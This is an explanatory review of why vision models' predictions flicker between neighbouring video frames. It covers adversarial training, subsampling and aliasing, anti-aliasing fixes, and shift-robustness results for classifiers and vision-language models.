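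The correlations are different for performance on anchor frames, which measures how well a model handles video footage in general. Resistance to attacks predicts it only weakly (0.30 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.35 on YTBB-Robust), while robustness to Gaussian blur predicts it better (0.67 and 0.57). Blur tests may therefore help predict which models will recognise objects in footage, but they are less useful for predicting flicker.

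### Video frames lie far outside the adversarial ball

It is surprising that adversarial training helps on video at all, because neighbouring frames differ so much. Gu and colleagues measured pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart and found that the largest change in any pixel value (the L-infinity distance) averaged 213, with a standard deviation of 49. The strongest L-infinity attack in the testbed changes each pixel value by at most 2.

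Fewer than 0.01% of the pairs where a model lost a correct answer were within the usual limit of 16. A nonzero share that small would require more than 10,000 failing pairs, so the researchers may have found none. Either way, nearly all flicker happens beyond this limit, where adversarial training gives no guarantee.

However, a network can give the right answer outside the ball. L-infinity distance also exaggerates how different two frames are, because it measures only the largest change among the roughly 150,000 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

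What adversarial training changes in a network suggests a possible reason for its effect on video. Yin and colleagues showed by experiment that it makes networks less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on coarse patterns. Small movements disturb fine detail most. If a pattern of wavelength λ moves by d pixels, the difference between the old and new pattern has a strength of

2 · |sin(πd / λ)|

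relative to the pattern itself. A shift of one pixel changes a pattern that repeats every four pixels by 141% of its strength, but one that repeats every 100 pixels by only 6%. A network that relies on coarse patterns might therefore respond less when the camera drifts or an animal turns slightly.

Applying the frequency explanation to video is conjecture, since Yin and colleagues did not test video frames, and some evidence counts against it. Training on Gaussian noise also makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, but it did not make them noticeably steadier on video. Nor does frequency reliably predict what a network will learn. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as synthetic fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

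Another conjecture is that adversarial training makes a network's scores change more slowly in every direction, even for image changes much larger than those it trained on. Yin and colleagues built networks that filter out fine detail from each picture before classifying it but have no adversarial training. If such networks also lay above the accuracy trend on the reviewed video sets, reliance on coarse patterns would be the more likely explanation.

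## Why small image changes alter predictions, and whether newer models still show it

The best-studied cause of abrupt changes in a prediction is subsampling, a step in which a network keeps only some of the values it has computed. Most of the evidence comes from still photographs that researchers shifted by a few pixels. Of the synthetic tests Gu and colleagues tried, robustness to shifts correlated most closely with robustness to video, though differences in accuracy may explain much of this correlation.

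### How subsampling makes a network sensitive to shifts

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so when the image moves one pixel to the right, the layer's output moves with it. Many networks end by averaging each feature over all positions, and the average doesn't depend on where the feature was. Azulay and Weiss point out that a network made only of such steps would give the same answer wherever the object appeared, even for images unlike any in its training set.

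Real networks also shrink the grid of values from layer to layer, mainly to save computation. Suppose a layer computes this row of values:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

If a row of feature values is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh, the next layer receives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same four positions give 1, 1, 1, 1. The one-pixel shift has changed the feature from absent to present everywhere in the next layer's input.

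The sampling theorem, a basic result in signal processing, explains the failure. Capturing a repeating pattern requires at least two samples per repeat. The pattern above repeats every two positions, but the network keeps only one value per repeat. A pattern too fine for the samples looks like a coarser one. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films seem to spin backwards.

Each subsampling step multiplies the effect of the earlier ones. Azulay and Weiss give a total subsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so its design guarantees an unchanged output only when the image moves by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one shift in 3,600. For all other shifts, stability depends on what the network has learned.

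One test of whether subsampling causes sensitivity to shifts used a small network without subsampling, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide. The network was about as accurate as a similar one with subsampling (around 80%), and shifts never changed its predictions. This is strong evidence that subsampling causes the sensitivity, but running a network without it on larger images would take far more computation.

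### How often one pixel changes a prediction

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks from the software packages PyTorch and Keras on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. In the crop test, they cut a random square from each photograph, resized it for the network, and repeated this with the square moved by one pixel. In the black-border test, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. A third test filled the border with colours blended from the photograph, and a fourth enlarged the shrunken photograph by one pixel.

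| Network | Package | Predictions changed: crop | Predictions changed: black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 7% | 19% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |

No attacker chose these shifts to cause errors. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same design, but one changed its prediction more than twice as often as the other in the crop test, so design alone does not determine how sensitive a network is.

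Near-ties between two classes cannot explain all of these changes. For the PyTorch ResNet50, the top class's score changed by an average of 4 percentage points in the crop test and 8.6 in the black-border test, including images whose prediction stayed the same.

### Centred photographs and borderline images

Networks normally train on random crops of each photograph, so its contents appear in many positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to ignore shifts only in images that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. When the researchers marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all were close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. A network can do well on such pictures without learning to recognise a small dog in a corner.

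They then measured how typical each test image was by comparing its internal representation with those of the ten most similar training images. In the crop test, one-pixel shifts changed almost no predictions for the most typical images but nearly 30% of those for the least typical.

Unusual images are also harder to classify, so more of them may lie close to a decision boundary, where two classes have equal scores. This is probably part of the explanation, because Azulay and Weiss found that a network's confidence in an image also predicts how sensitive other networks are to shifts of that image, though apparently less well than typicality does. Video frames often show their subject off-centre or partly hidden, which could make both problems worse than in photographs.

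### Blurring before subsampling

A standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. If each value in the row 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes half its old value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, every value becomes 0.5. The network then keeps the same numbers before and after the shift, but it can no longer distinguish the fine pattern from a uniform one.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) built this anti-aliasing into existing networks. Many of them use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small group. This is equivalent to finding the largest value around every position and then subsampling, and Zhang added the blur between these two steps. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max-pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the row by one position changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur,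 the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which differ much less and have the same average.

Zhang measured how often a network gives the same class to two differently shifted crops of an ImageNet image. Blurring over two, three and five positions raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring removes information.

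Higher accuracy explains little of the gain in consistency from blurring. Moving from ResNet-50 to the deeper ResNet-101 raised accuracy by 1.2 points and consistency by 0.6. At that rate, the accuracy gained from blurring would raise consistency by less than half a point, but the strongest blur raised it by about four times that much.

Zhang also tested the networks on ImageNet-P, a set of short artificial clips, each made by applying small changes such as noise, motion blur, snow or rotation to one photograph. Anti-aliasing with the strongest blur filter cut ResNet-50's flip rate from 7.9% to 6.9%, so it helps with more than shifts, at least on edited images.

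Azulay and Weiss found that much of the problem remained in networks with Zhang's strongest blur. A one-pixel shift changed about 15% of predictions when the picture was much smaller than those in training, and up to 20% on the least typical photographs.

Azulay and Weiss explain this by the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. For example, if a row of zeros with a single 1 is blurred with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and only every second value is kept, the nonzero values are either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on the position of the 1. Both add up to 8, so a final average would be the same for both positions. But networks usually apply a threshold first, for example by subtracting 5 from each value and setting negative results to zero. The first row then adds up to 0 and the second to 1. (Azulay and Weiss print 6 for the second, which leaves out the subtraction.) The total now depends on the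 position of the 1 again. Whether this happens in a given network depends on the weights and thresholds it learned.

Another approach chooses which values to keep based on the image's content. When subsampling the row 0, 1, 0, 1, the network can keep either the 0s or the 1s. If it always keeps the set with the larger values, it keeps the 1s whether the row starts with 0 or 1. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses this idea and tests it with circular shifts, in which pixels that leave the picture on one side return on the other. These shifts separate the effect of subsampling from that of the border. However, a moving camera does not produce circular shifts, because new parts of the scene enter at the edge.

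### What real video frames add

The testbed of Taori and colleagues includes 27 anti-aliased networks, made by adding each of Zhang's three blurs to nine designs. When the researchers compared anchor frames with their worst neighbour frames, they singled out the adversarially trained networks and Noisy Student as exceptions and did not mention anti-aliasing. Their paper does not list separate video scores for the 27 networks, but the full results are in a public file accompanying *imagenet testbed*.

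A large benefit would probably have stood out, but a two-point gain, like the one Zhang measured for shifts, could easily have gone unnoticed because it is about as large as the margin of error on one network's accuracy drop.

Protection against shifts may also help less on video. Azulay and Weiss show that it can extend to a picture whose parts move separately, such as an animal's head and body, as long as each feature detector responds to only one moving part. It does not extend to a head that turns and brings new surfaces into view.

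Earlier experiments on real frames indirectly test the other suspected causes. Fine-tuning two ResNets on ordinary video did not make them steadier on ImageNet-Vid-Robust than expected from their accuracy, as it should have if training on centred photographs were the main cause. Training on blurred photographs did not reduce the accuracy drop on YTBB-Robust, which counts against blur as the main cause. Near-ties cannot explain why object detectors misplace their boxes. The effect of video compression is still unsettled.

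The direct evidence on pose is weaker. It comes mainly from individual videos, such as the one of the polar bear. Another, in a later version of Azulay and Weiss's paper, shows the score for the correct class collapsing as an otter moves slightly. Blur and lighting can also change between frames, so these videos do not isolate the effect of pose.

Replacing convolutional networks with transformers does not solve the problem either. Shankar and colleagues tested both kinds of model on real video frames, and all the models became significantly less accurate, although CLIP lost much less accuracy than most.

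### Are more accurate networks better or worse at handling shifts?

In 2018, Azulay and Weiss concluded that modern networks were less stable under shifts than older ones. A year later, Gu and colleagues found instead that more accurate networks were more robust both to shifts and to changes between video frames.

Gu and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the images were shifted. They moved the crop within a larger picture, which leaves no empty border and keeps the object at a familiar size. Azulay and Weiss based their conclusion on small pictures placed inside a larger frame, which look quite different from the training images. The later version of Azulay and Weiss's study supports this explanation. One-pixel changes altered about 10% of predictions when the picture nearly filled the frame, but about 30% for the more modern networks when the picture was 100 pixels wide.

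A one-pixel shift is also larger relative to a small picture, at 1% of the width of a 100-pixel picture but only 0.4% of a 224-pixel one. Stability also depends on the trained network used. In the black-border test, ResNet50 was far less stable than the older VGG16 in the Keras versions (29% against 11%), but the PyTorch versions were nearly equal (20% and 18%).

Gu and colleagues' result is more relevant to video, because neighbouring frames have no artificial border and the object stays about the same size. More accurate networks have fewer borderline cases of every kind, so the result does not show that they have become better at ignoring shifts in particular.

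### Networks trained on much larger collections

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss repeated the crop test on newer networks. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, took a 224 by 224 crop, and moved it. They tested 1,000 photographs in which the object stays visible in every possible crop.

Their table gives the percentage of labels that stayed the same after a random shift and after the most damaging shift. These two measures differ much as conditional accuracy and worst-frame accuracy do. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the percentage of labels that changed.

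| Network | Accuracy | Random shift of 1 pixel | Worst shift of 1 pixel | Worst shift of up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 24.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

OpenCLIP is a public counterpart of CLIP trained on 2 billion captioned images, and DINOv2 was trained without labels on a very large image collection. Neither model is unusually stable. DINOv2 changes its prediction about half as often as ResNet-50, but so does ConvNeXt-L, which is almost as accurate as DINOv2 and was trained only on ImageNet. Training at larger scale therefore seems to help mostly by making a network more accurate.

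AFC is a version of ConvNeXt-T whose design guarantees stability under circular shifts. It is less accurate than ConvNeXt-T, but the worst one-pixel shift changes only about a quarter as many of its labels. So on edited images, changing how a network subsamples can make its predictions more stable even when accuracy does not improve.

The right-hand column gives a rough idea of how much flicker camera movement could cause. For 30% of the photographs, at least one shift of up to nine pixels changes ResNet-50's label. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a model of the same design misclassifies at least one neighbouring frame for at least 22% of the anchor frames it gets right, so shifts alone could cause changes on a similar scale. The comparison is loose because the photographs are sorted into 1,000 narrow classes, where even a change from husky to malamute counts. The worst shift is also chosen from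 many more alternatives than the 20 neighbouring frames.

Shifman and Weiss put more weight on a stricter measure, which uses each network's internal representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For DINOv2, some one-pixel shift changed the closest match in 38% of cases. This shows that the representation can change even when the label doesn't, but the measure may exaggerate the size of the change. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, the two best matches may be almost equally similar to the original, so a tiny change can reverse their order.

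Their remedy works without retraining. For each image, a program gives every possible smaller crop a score by a fixed rule and passes only the crop with the highest score to the network. After a small shift, most of the same crops are still available, so the program usually picks the same one and the network receives exactly the same pixels. If the rule is equally likely to favour any position, the share of images that no shift of up to Δ pixels can affect is at least

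( (m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ) )²

where m is the number of crop positions along each side. With 140-pixel crops from a 224-pixel image, m is 85, which guarantees stability for 91% of images under one-pixel shifts but only 42% under shifts of up to nine pixels. In practice, the method reduced DINOv2's label changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

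The guarantee requires a crop whose pixels are identical before and after the shift. Neighbouring video frames rarely share one, because noise, compression and movement change pixel values. The program could then jump to a different part of the picture between frames, adding flicker.

### Vision-language models

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about an image instead of choosing from a list of classes. They typically process the image with a transformer, which cuts it into separate patches. This is a kind of subsampling, since a one-pixel shift moves some content from each patch into the next. Shifman and Weiss saw DINOv2's scores rise and fall repeatedly as they shifted an image, and they attribute this to the model's patches.

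For *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya made 27 edited versions of each test image and counted how often a model's answer changed. Some versions shifted the image sideways by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four, and pixels that moved off one side reappeared on the other. The questions had short, fixed answers such as "yes" or "no". They tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the first 560 images of NaturalBench, a benchmark that pairs each question with two images that need different answers.

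| Edit | GPT-4o: answers changed | Images affected at least once | Gemini 2.0 Flash: answers changed | Images affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8% | 19% | 7% | 17% |
| Padding or cropping | 8% | 18% | 7% | 17% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 8% | 15% | 8% | 16% |
| Shrinking to 90% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 6% |

The changes are concentrated on certain images. At least one of the eight shifts changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of images, but if each shift had an independent 8% chance of changing the answer, the figure would be about 49%. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models are much more likely to be right on questions where their answer is stable, which suggests that many of the unstable questions are hard for them.

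Each of the four edits changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers, even though a 30-degree rotation alters an image far more than a shift of a few pixels. One possible explanation is that the same group of questions is fragile under every edit. Another is that the model sometimes gives different answers even when the image is unchanged. The researchers turned off random sampling, but hosted models can still vary slightly from run to run. Sending each unaltered image several times would show how much of the 8% comes from the edits.

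Five smaller open models gave similar results on NaturalBench, with shifts changing 4% to 8% of answers and affecting 11% to 24% of images. LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest figures, but it first shrinks every image to 336 pixels. This also shrinks the shift in large images, which may partly explain the model's apparent stability. In one example from another open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a two-pixel shift changed a "yes" to a "no", and the probability of the answer swung widely instead of staying near 50%.

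GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models by late 2026, so their figures do not describe current commercial systems. More recently, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families under 133 kinds and strengths of image editing.

On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, the nine models in the main comparison answered 85% to 91% correctly when the images were unedited. Mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels within small neighbourhoods, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The largest loss was 34 points, and edits that resampled or warped the image did the most harm. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The worst mild edit lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 7.0 points in the 4-billion-parameter version, 8.3 in the 8-billion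 version and 6.1 in the 30-billion version.

These results show that newer models remain sensitive to small spatial changes. The fall in accuracy can understate how many answers changed, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. The many mild edits that lower a model's accuracy by less than a point may therefore still change its answers. Like the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, this benchmark uses edited still images, so its figures don't measure how often predictions flicker between real video frames.
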